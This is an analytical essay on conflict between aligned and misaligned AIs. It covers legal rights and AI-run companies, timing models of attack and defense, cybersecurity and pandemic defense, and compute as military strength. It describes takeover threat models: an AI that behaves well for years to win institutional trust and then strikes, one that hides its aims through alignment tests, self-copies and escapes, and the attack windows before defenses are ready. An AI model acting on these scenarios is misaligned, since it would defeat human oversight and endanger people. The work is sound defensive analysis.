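Proponents of this argument expect trade between humans and AIs to remain worthwhile even if AIs become better than people at every job. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains from having one, because she has more time for surgery. But this would fail if the AIs valued the resources needed to keep humans alive, such as energy, more than the work humans could do for them.

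War is also wasteful. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each side more than 40%. This is a better argument for peace than for human influence, though. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. A peaceful deal that left humans with 10% would still be better for both sides than fighting, but humans would have lost most of their influence.

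The rights could also make things worse. An AI might trade peacefully until it was rich and capable enough to win with few losses, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this and suggest attaching duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, or if it bought weapons or political influence. The penalty would depend on how far the offense helped the AI become ungovernable, since the AI might not yet have hurt anyone. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would probably hurt AIs much more than people.

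They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, largely because in their model an AI of this kind is almost certain to attack if it has no rights. That is a strong assumption when some AIs are aligned and others are not. The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, leaving out aligned AIs that might defend people. A misaligned AI facing such defenders might stay peaceful even without rights, and giving it property could then add to the danger.

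### Companies run by AIs

An AI can't usefully own property or pay a fine if nobody can tell which AI it is. It may copy itself, work in a swarm with other companies' models, and disappear when the job is done. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it would be able to hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

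The human owners would disclose their names when they set up the company. An AI manager would receive a secret digital key that lets it act for the company, and could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Sellers could check these permissions against a public registry. If one of the AIs caused damage using the company's credentials, the victim could sue the company, whichever AI was responsible. An AI needs money to buy the compute it needs to run, so the managers would have good reason to supervise the AIs they let in.

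Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to register in this way before they take actions that affect the public, and require businesses to check that they have. An escaped AI would then be like a person without a bank account, and would struggle to buy compute from honest sellers. It could still steal compute or find a dishonest seller. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with.

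They also argue that these companies could help defend people. Even unaligned AIs that profit from trade and legal order would have reason to stop a rogue AI that threatened to disrupt both, and they could act together against it. If the argument is right, people wouldn't have to rely only on aligned AIs, which would be especially useful if few AIs were aligned.

*How to Count AIs* only sketches this argument, and there are reasons to doubt it. One is that each company might leave stopping a rogue AI to the others. Suppose the rogue would cost each of 1,000 companies $10 million, and stopping it would cost $500 million. Together the companies would lose $10 billion, so stopping it is worthwhile, but no single company would spend $500 million to save $10 million. Governments could solve this by taxing all of them to pay for a common defense. A harder problem is that AIs that expected the rogue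 to win might join it in return for a share of the gains.

The AIs might also have little to lose, because the human owners could take the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

If the companies did very well, AIs could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that people would still have the vote, and could tax the companies and share out the money. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical industries, or require developers to vary their training so that AIs don't all have the same goals. These measures depend on politicians remaining independent of some very rich companies, so the proposed ban on buying political influence would be very important.

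### When the trusted AI is misaligned

All these advantages go to the AI that institutions trust, even if it is misaligned. A misaligned AI can gain that trust by behaving well for years. If its developer and its government trust it, it gets the contracts, the data centers and the army's cooperation, which is why Kokotajlo expects such an AI to win even a long war.

A misaligned AI could manage supplies for a defense ministry for five years without a serious mistake, then recommend buying robots from a factory it also runs, with officials approving each purchase. If a small company's aligned AI became suspicious, it would have no right to inspect the ministry's computers. Breaking in to look for evidence would be a crime, and the police would protect the misaligned AI.

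A police AI couldn't intervene either, because the supply manager has committed no crime. Legislators could change the law, but Salib and Goldstein warn that coordinated legal change is slow and costly, and unlikely to come when people need it. They were arguing for early reform, but the same delay would protect a misaligned AI that already had the law on its side.

Arbel and colleagues consider an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to attack. They reply that their system would make it gather resources under legal oversight, so the authorities could confiscate them. This could work if officials recognized the danger while they still had the power to act. It would help much less if those officials relied on the same AI for advice.

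Law and institutions should therefore help most against a sudden attack by an escaped AI, which has no lawful standing and has to steal or hide whatever it uses. In a slow build-up, they could help the attacker.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also distrust an AI for reasons that have little to do with whether it is aligned. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

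Whatever the merits of this case, the government's worry would apply to almost any defensive AI from a private company. A developer that can repair a faulty model can also change it in ways the customer doesn't want. Cutting off the developer's access would remove that risk, but it would also shut out the people best able to fix the model. The dispute was also a poor test of alignment, because it was about who controls Claude. A developer that unknowingly sold the Pentagon a misaligned model, and asked for no restrictions, would have avoided it.

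Chatham House sees the dispute as a sign of the dangers companies face when they work closely with governments. It also describes a wider push by countries to develop their own AI and depend less on others. This could give the world more independent defenders, making it less likely that one misaligned system would control them all. But governments that trust only their own AIs may not let another country's defender into their networks, even when both AIs are trying to stop the same attacker.

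## How a head start decides the outcome

An attacker keeps working while a defender waits for access to a network, and may also have started first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who prefer a world of many AIs to one dominant AI, built a simple model of how much such a head start matters. In the model, two AIs want power, and the first tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Their paper is a draft for comment, and there seems to be no final version.

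### The lag-attack-defense model

Takeoff, in this model, begins when an AI comes into existence. It ends when the AI is acting on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defense. An attack is anything that permanently takes power away from a rival that hasn't completed a defense. The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts, which the model assumes is the same for both AIs.
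- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defense.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes at TT + AT. The second AI starts later, so its defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if

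TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

Trains work the same way. If two equally fast trains leave 15 minutes apart, they arrive 15 minutes apart, however long the line is.

The model favors the attacker because the second AI has to make up the lag. If attack and defense both take 20 days, a one-day lag is enough for the first AI to win. The first AI also wins whenever defense takes longer than attack, even with no lag, and whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions are fairly likely, partly because hacking seems to favor attackers when neither side has invested much.

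The lag-attack-defense model contradicts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view of takeoff. In Bostrom's example, an AI with a six-month lead needs nine months to reach the point where its progress speeds up, and another three to become a strong superintelligence. It finishes in month 12, but its rival reaches the speed-up only in month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the model, the leader's greater capability makes no difference, because a completed defense works however capable the attacker is. Bostrom's view is more plausible, since a superintelligence would probably find holes in a defense built by a much weaker AI.

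### Two worked cases

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat each one as a bell curve, with an average and a standard deviation (SD) that measures the spread. They give two examples, shown here in days:

| Lag | Attack | Defense | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | almost 100% |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.3% |

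In the first case, the defense is ready an average of 63 days after the first AI finishes takeoff, and the attack comes after an average of 6. In the second, the defense takes an average of 18 days and the attack 30, so the defender has an average of 12 days to spare. If the three times are independent, the standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The attacker wins only if the margin falls about 2.75 standard deviations or more below its average, which happens roughly 0.3% of the time.

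These are very confident forecasts for events that nobody has seen. If each standard deviation were three times as large, the attacker's chance in the second case would rise to about 18%.

A lag of fixed length also matters more as AIs get faster. In another of their examples, the attack takes 100 days, the defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If both AIs had fewer resources and needed 50% more time, the attack would take 150 days. The lag would still be 51 days, because it depends on when each project started, so the defense would be ready after 126 days and the defender would win. Whether a defender can be three or six months behind and still win therefore depends largely on whether an attack takes days or, as Davidson expects of a takeover, years.

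### A misaligned leader and an aligned follower

Neither AI in the original model needs anyone's permission. The version below is an extension that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein didn't propose. The leader is misaligned, the follower is aligned, and people need an approval time, H, before they let the follower put its defense in place. The leader wins if

AT < LT + DT + H

If the attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 and the defense takes 10, the defense is ready 25 days after the leader's takeoff ends, five days before the attack finishes. If approving the defense takes another week, it is ready two days too late.

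| Case | Attack | Defense ready | Defense holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait for approval | Day 30 | Day 25 | Yes |
| A week of approval | Day 30 | Day 32 | No |
| A week of approval, but people fixed most weaknesses beforehand, so defense takes 3 days | Day 30 | Day 25 | Yes |
| A week of approval, and both AIs need twice as long because compute is scarce | Day 60 | Day 42 | Yes |
| No wait for approval, but both AIs work three times as fast | Day 10 | Day 18 | No |

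In the last case, advance permission doesn't help, because the attack comes before the follower has finished its own takeoff. Fixing weaknesses early or shortening the lag would help more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that developers use AI to find and patch weaknesses automatically, partly because this would help against a misaligned AI whether or not it had rivals.

Takeoff time no longer cancels out if alignment makes the follower's takeoff longer. The paper mentions that an alignment tax would require separate takeoff times for each AI, but doesn't work out an example. If alignment added 30 days to the follower's takeoff, its defense would be ready on day 55 even with no wait for approval. If it added more than a year, as Kokotajlo expects, a week's wait for approval would hardly matter. Faster approval therefore helps most when the two sides are already close.

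The extension also gives the attacker a deadline. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, analyzed games like chess with a clock, in which both players can think while only one player's time runs down. Seven proved that an attack is worthwhile only between the moment it is ready and the moment the defense is. In one example, the attack is ready after two units of thinking and the defense after three, so the attacker has to move after exactly two. With a week of approval, the misaligned leader's opportunity lasts from day 30 to day 32. So an AI that hides its aims can't always wait until it is more certain of success if people are building defenses in the meantime. But Seven's players can see each other's preparations, whereas a real attacker might misjudge the deadline.

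### An aligned leader that will not strike first

If the aligned AI is ahead, the lag works in its favor. The misaligned follower's attack succeeds only if

LT + AT < DT + H

Without H, this is the condition Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give for a follower that attacks. With the same numbers as before, the attack comes on day 45. If people take a week to approve the defense, it is ready on day 17. They could take almost five weeks to approve it and it would still be ready in time.

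An aligned leader that won't strike first leaves its rival free to improve and try again, so its defenses have to keep working for as long as the rival exists. It may also want to slow down for safety research, which uses up its lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leader could stop before its rival caught up. The leader and follower are countries, and the figures come from a scenario rather than measurements. The follower starts six months behind, and at first 81% of its progress comes from adopting the leader's advances. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to adopt, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

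In Gan's main scenario, the leader could stay ahead by spending about 0.9% of its compute on making its AI more capable, although its lead would shrink. A long pause is riskier because compute keeps growing. If both countries paused for two years and the follower then secretly resumed, it would catch up in 5.7 months. RAND, a research organization, has also modeled how economic feedback could make a temporary lead in AI last.

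Developers can give defenders a head start by giving them a new model first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modeled this for software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The estimates imply that if both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average and the defender needs about 10 to release a repair. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about 12 weeks, which makes the race roughly even.

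When both sides received the same model at the same time, attacks became more frequent as the model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and the defender did only slightly better. Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start for defenders in the Mythos case was about 24 weeks. That number depends on how much they assumed the developer loses from delay, and their success rates came from a panel of simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. The finding that defenders should get new models first is more reliable than the number of weeks, because a pre-release for defenders remained the best policy in at least 80% of their trials for every new model.

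### One decisive attack

In the lag-attack-defense model, a defense that is two days late is worthless. This assumption is usually too harsh for software. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the attacker can strike every week, but each attack does less damage as more people install the patch, so a late defense still helps. The assumption is more realistic for an engineered plague, because late protection can't save people who are already dying.

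The model also overstates defenders' chances, because it assumes that one completed defense stops every later attack. A defender that survives day 30 will probably face a new kind of attack on day 60.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. Rivals might steal the leader's model, which would shorten the lag, or sabotage the leader, which would lengthen the attack time. Current security can't prevent theft by a well-resourced state. Theft would be less useful to an aligned follower, though, because the stolen model would be misaligned.

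A more serious limitation is that the defense in this model protects an AI, not people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that their model doesn't suit a conflict between AIs and humanity. Humans have no takeoff or lag, and defeating them would be more like a conventional war than a hack. An aligned AI could secure its own servers by day 25, years before people had air filters in most buildings. The model can only be used to judge whether people would survive if DT is the time needed to protect them.

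### Uncertain times

Bell curves with small spreads make the winner look nearly certain. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, used much more variable times to study what happens when a developer gives a model to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone. Each event is equally likely to happen on any day if it hasn't happened yet. The chance that defenders have protection in place before adversaries get a similar model, and before the public release, is

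μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, then μ is 0.5 per year and λ is 4 per year. A one-year head start then succeeds only about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better, because adversaries usually have their own model within months.

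The same assumption also changes the result when the misaligned system leads. Suppose the lag is exactly 15 days, but the attack takes 30 days on average and the defense 10. The chance that the attack hasn't come by day 15 is 61%. From then on, the defender is three times as fast and wins 75% of the time, so the defense holds about 45% of the time overall. Waiting a week for approval lowers this to 36%. With fixed times, the same week turned certain success into certain failure. Real uncertainty probably lies between these extremes, so a short delay lowers the defender's chances but seldom decides the outcome alone.

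Uncertainty also affects whether an AI attacks. If an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it values a failed attack at 50 instead, a chance above 20% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want failed attacks to leave the attacker much worse off. They also want AIs to be unsure who is ahead, because an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

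That second suggestion is in tension with Goldstein's later paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* It argues that the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities makes war between AIs and humans more likely, because two sides that misjudge each other can fail to reach a deal. The draft avoids this problem by assuming that the AIs can't bargain. If they can, hiding information from them to prevent a war might cause one.

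### More than two AIs

A leader that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. If it has an 80% chance against each of five rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 33%. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks. But if all five share a weakness, one attack could work on all of them, and the leader's chance of beating them all would be close to 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see an advantage in having many AIs of different kinds, but they acknowledge that this would make it harder to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to align every AI with the same method.

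The surviving rivals may not be aligned either, and people need protection from whichever misaligned AI attacks first. Under Commey's assumption about timing, if ten misaligned AIs each took 30 days on average to prepare an attack, the first attack would come after three days on average. Ten defenders would speed up the first defense in the same way, but the others benefit only if they can copy it, which is much easier with a software repair than with air filters.

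## Attack and defense in computer security and biology

A software fix is easy to copy, but somebody has to find the flaw first, and attackers are searching for it too. If both sides have equally good AI, the result depends largely on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much effort an attack takes compared with stopping it. Otto and SammyDMartin estimate that attackers have a moderate advantage in computer security and a strong one in biology, though they call these estimates speculative.

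### When both sides search harder

Better AI lets attackers and defenders do more with the same money, so its effect is similar to both sides investing more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and repairs them all. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is 1 − D/N, so the average number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is

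A × (1 − D/N)

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker has an average of 9 zero-days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. As each side finds more than 50, the number of zero-days falls because the defender has found most of what the attacker finds.

The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. The last column below drops that assumption and supposes that they repair only half.

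| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, they never reach the later stage that favors them, and more searching by both sides only gives attackers more flaws to exploit.

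Even if defenders fix every flaw they find, they have to find nearly all of them. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has about one zero-day on average, and one may be enough. The model also leaves out the flaws that programmers add as they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage only if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

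The model also assumes that the two searches are independent, which probably makes it too pessimistic. If both sides use similar AI, they may find the same flaws, and if they found exactly the same ones, the attacker would have no zero-days. Older research suggested that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaw, but it studied human searchers.

The pattern appears only when defenders can eventually cover every point an attacker might use, and when a covered point is safe. Missile defense probably fails the first condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, and the defender fires one at every missile, about 2 out of 10 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, about 20 get through, so the targeted ship is in more danger.

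### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has become much better at finding software flaws since 2025. On CyberGym, an academic test, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

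In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 by June. Anthropic also searched open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It privately reports flaws to the people who maintain each program and gives them time to release a fix before it publishes the details.

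Repairs have come much more slowly than discoveries. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 new reports a week and made about 23 repairs a week. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

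That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without a review by an outside security firm, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing. The count also leaves out any flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. But 12% is so far below the 50% required by the simple model that better counting may not change the conclusion for open-source software.

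Critics think the program has achieved less than Anthropic suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 repairs. KIberblick, a German website that covers AI security, explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck used the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Perhaps the repairs came in time, or most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

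The main shortage is of people to check the results. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Sending unchecked reports moves that work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. An AI that could reliably check reports and write repairs would therefore help defenders more than one that found more flaws.

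Some evidence suggests that different searchers now find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. In an earlier case, VulnCheck noted that the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Overlap helps defenders when someone fixes the flaw, but until then it means that an attacker may already know about it.

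### After the repair

Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then break into computers whose owners haven't updated. Specialists call these flaws N-days, and Anthropic says they cause a large fraction of the real harm in computer security. AI helps attackers because it can read the repair and write an attack quickly, while many owners still have to test the update and wait for a convenient time to install it. If owners take nine weeks to install an update, as Landolt and colleagues assumed, an attacker who needs three days to write an attack has about two months to find victims.

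Early access lets defenders start sooner, though it can't remove this delay. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter urging companies to use the "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

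That window may be short. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the country will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and that years of cheap technology have left it exposed. Hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that is hard to update, so a fix may never reach them.

### The December 2026 cryptography warning

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed (Anthropic 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and haven't named the algorithms.

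They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain had confirmed the discovery as new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing these attacks endangered nobody because neither affected any system in use. In December, the same openness could have given attackers a method years before everyone was ready.

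Replacing cryptography takes longer than installing an ordinary update, because an organization has to find every place where it uses a weak algorithm, including in equipment it can't update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which these weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027. Most organizations will probably be slower. The journalist Greg Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the US government had already moved the deadline for its own systems from 2035 to 2030.

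Some of the damage may also be impossible to repair. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A hospital that changes its cryptography in 2027 will protect the records it sends from then on, but not the records that adversaries copied in 2026.

The episode is encouraging because the first people known to have found the weaknesses reported them. A misaligned AI that found them first could have kept them secret and used them for years. But the two companies found them separately, which suggests that others could soon do the same. As the companies point out in their statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Defenders need years to make full use of their head start, and nobody outside knows how long it is.

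### Racing a plague

Biology is harder for defenders because a germ copies itself, while people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. The attacker can also prepare a pathogen in secret, perhaps for months or years, but defenders usually start work only when they notice an outbreak.

Suppose defenders notice a new disease when 1,000 people have caught it, and the number of infections doubles every five days. A vaccine ready 100 days later would arrive after 20 doublings, when about a billion people have caught the disease. This is a pessimistic case, because real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home and fewer are left to infect.

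| Change | Infections when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|
| None | 1 billion |
| Defenders notice at 10 infections instead of 1,000 | 10 million |
| The vaccine takes 50 days instead of 100 | 1 million |
| Infections double every 10 days instead of every 5 | 1 million |

Slowing the spread by half is as useful as making the vaccine in half the time, which strengthens Buterin's case for installing filters and sensors in advance.

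A hundred days would be very fast, since the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, and billions of people waited longer for a dose. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the genome's publication, and most of the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved less than a week. It would have to speed up trials and manufacturing to make a large difference. An attacker may gain more from AI than a defender, since lack of expertise is one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon.

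Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest which defenses might improve with investment. There are too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine against each, but they reach people by far fewer routes, mainly air, touch, food, water and insects. Protecting a whole route would defend against every germ that depends on it. Almost no buildings have such protection today, so attackers probably still have the advantage.

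*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) was more hopeful. According to the summary in *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Tabarrok argued that a century of progress made attackers and defenders far more capable in computing and biology without shifting the balance much, and that AI might do the same. Part of his evidence was that a long record of deaths in conflict shows no clear trend. O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths don't measure the balance. For example, countries have little defense against a large nuclear attack, but nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, because governments fear retaliation. The record is therefore less reassuring about an attacker that doesn't fear retaliation.

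### The single domain theorem

Otto and SammyDMartin hope that defenses will work like slices of Swiss cheese, with each layer covering the holes in the one before it. But they say the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and that win is enough for takeover. They call this the "single domain theorem".

If it applies, defenders should worry about their weakest domain rather than their average strength. Suppose an AI could take over by winning in any one of five domains, and defenders have a 90% chance of holding each. If the results are independent, defenders have only a 59% chance of holding all five.

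The theorem is true almost by definition, because a victory that is sufficient for takeover leaves defenders nothing else to do. It is much less clear that any single domain is sufficient. In Otto and SammyDMartin's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, convinces a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. This attack needs hacking, persuasion and a working weapon. Monitoring software could catch the escape, the person could refuse, or the weapon could require two officers to turn keys. If each of these defenses independently works half the time, the attack succeeds one time in eight.

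They accept that defenders could interrupt the sequence, and they illustrate this with a fictional AI called LogiCore-7. It hides its aims well enough to pass its alignment tests and then secretly copies itself onto other systems. Security software and wider monitoring detect the pattern, and people shut the AI down. The story illustrates how layered defenses could work, but it isn't evidence that they would.

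Layers of defense help much less when they share a weakness, as they would if the monitors, the officers' orders and the weapon's lock all relied on the same broken cryptography. A highly contagious germ also spreads so fast that, once it is loose, defenders have few ways left to interrupt it. Biology may therefore be the domain where a single successful attack is most likely to kill people on a huge scale. Even that might not be enough for takeover, because an AI that wanted control would still have to defeat the survivors and keep its own power stations running.

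### When cheaper defense doesn't reduce harm

If attackers are ahead in a domain, making defense cheaper does little good unless people use it. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, found that some security teams were already overwhelmed by new threats and by the choice of products to buy.

A deeper criticism, from an essay on the blog The Course Correct, is that there is no single offense-defense balance, because the costs depend on who is fighting, where and for what. Two rivals have at least two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose country A must spend $3 to attack or $6 to defend for every dollar country B spends. B must then spend about 17 cents to attack or 33 cents to defend for every dollar A spends. Attack is cheaper for both, so each has a reason to strike first. If better technology cut A's cost of defense from $6 to $4, attack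 would still be cheaper for both. The cost would have to fall below $3 to change that.

Defending against one enemy can help another. In the essay's main example, a country builds walls to keep out a neighbor's army. A third country has a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce travel between the countries, which makes the weapon safer for the third country to use. A vaccine could have the same effect if an attacker gave it to its own population first. This danger comes from human attackers, since a misaligned AI can't catch the disease, though an AI might also hold back while it still needed people to maintain its hardware.

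*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a related conclusion from a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on weapons and any war is large. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less damaging. Partial progress toward defense could therefore leave both states worse off. This result is much less relevant to a conflict with a misaligned AI, because even a quick defeat could kill the losers or permanently take away their control.

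## What a larger share of compute buys

A country's army can grow only as fast as the country can recruit and train people. An AI can copy itself in minutes, so the size of an AI force would depend mostly on how many chips it could use. The side with more compute can run more copies or faster ones, and it can also do more research.

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training can run many copies on the same chips. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the compute used to train the first AI of roughly human ability could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and relies on a forecast of its training cost, so the real number could be very different.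 The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

Running copies faster usually means running fewer of them. Suppose a company's chips can run 8,000 copies at normal speed, or 1,000 copies four times as fast. The fast group does half as much total work. But if a repair takes one normal-speed copy eight hours and can't be divided among several, a fast copy finishes it in two. The normal-speed group is better for checking 8,000 computers at once.

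The gain from research is harder to predict. More compute allows more experiments, but ten times as many experiments probably won't produce ten times as many discoveries, because some repeat each other and others have to wait for earlier results.

### Battles of attrition

How much a larger force helps depends on the kind of fight. During World War I, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two kinds of battle in which each side wears the other down.

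Lanchester's linear law describes battles in which soldiers fight one against one, like spearmen in a narrow pass. An army's strength is then its number of soldiers multiplied by the effectiveness of each, so an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers who are each ten times as effective to have an equal fight.

In the other, everyone can aim at the same enemies, as riflemen can on open ground. An army's strength is then the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers, so an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers who are 100 times as effective to match its opponent. If the soldiers were equally effective, the larger army would fire ten times as many shots at a tenth as many people, putting each soldier in the smaller army in 100 times as much danger as each soldier in the larger one.

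If 1,000 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the end, the larger army loses 100 soldiers under the linear law. Under the square law it loses only about 5, because √(1,000² − 100²), or about 995, survive.

The larger side gets the full advantage of the square law only if its forces fight together. Suppose the 1,000 have to guard 20 towns, with 50 soldiers in each, and the 100 attack one town at a time. The attackers win the first battle with about 87 soldiers left, the second with 71 and the third with 50, so they don't meet an equal force until the fourth. Aligned AIs would have a similar problem. They might have 90% of the world's compute and still be outnumbered inside one hospital's network, because they also have to protect banks, power stations and every other hospital.

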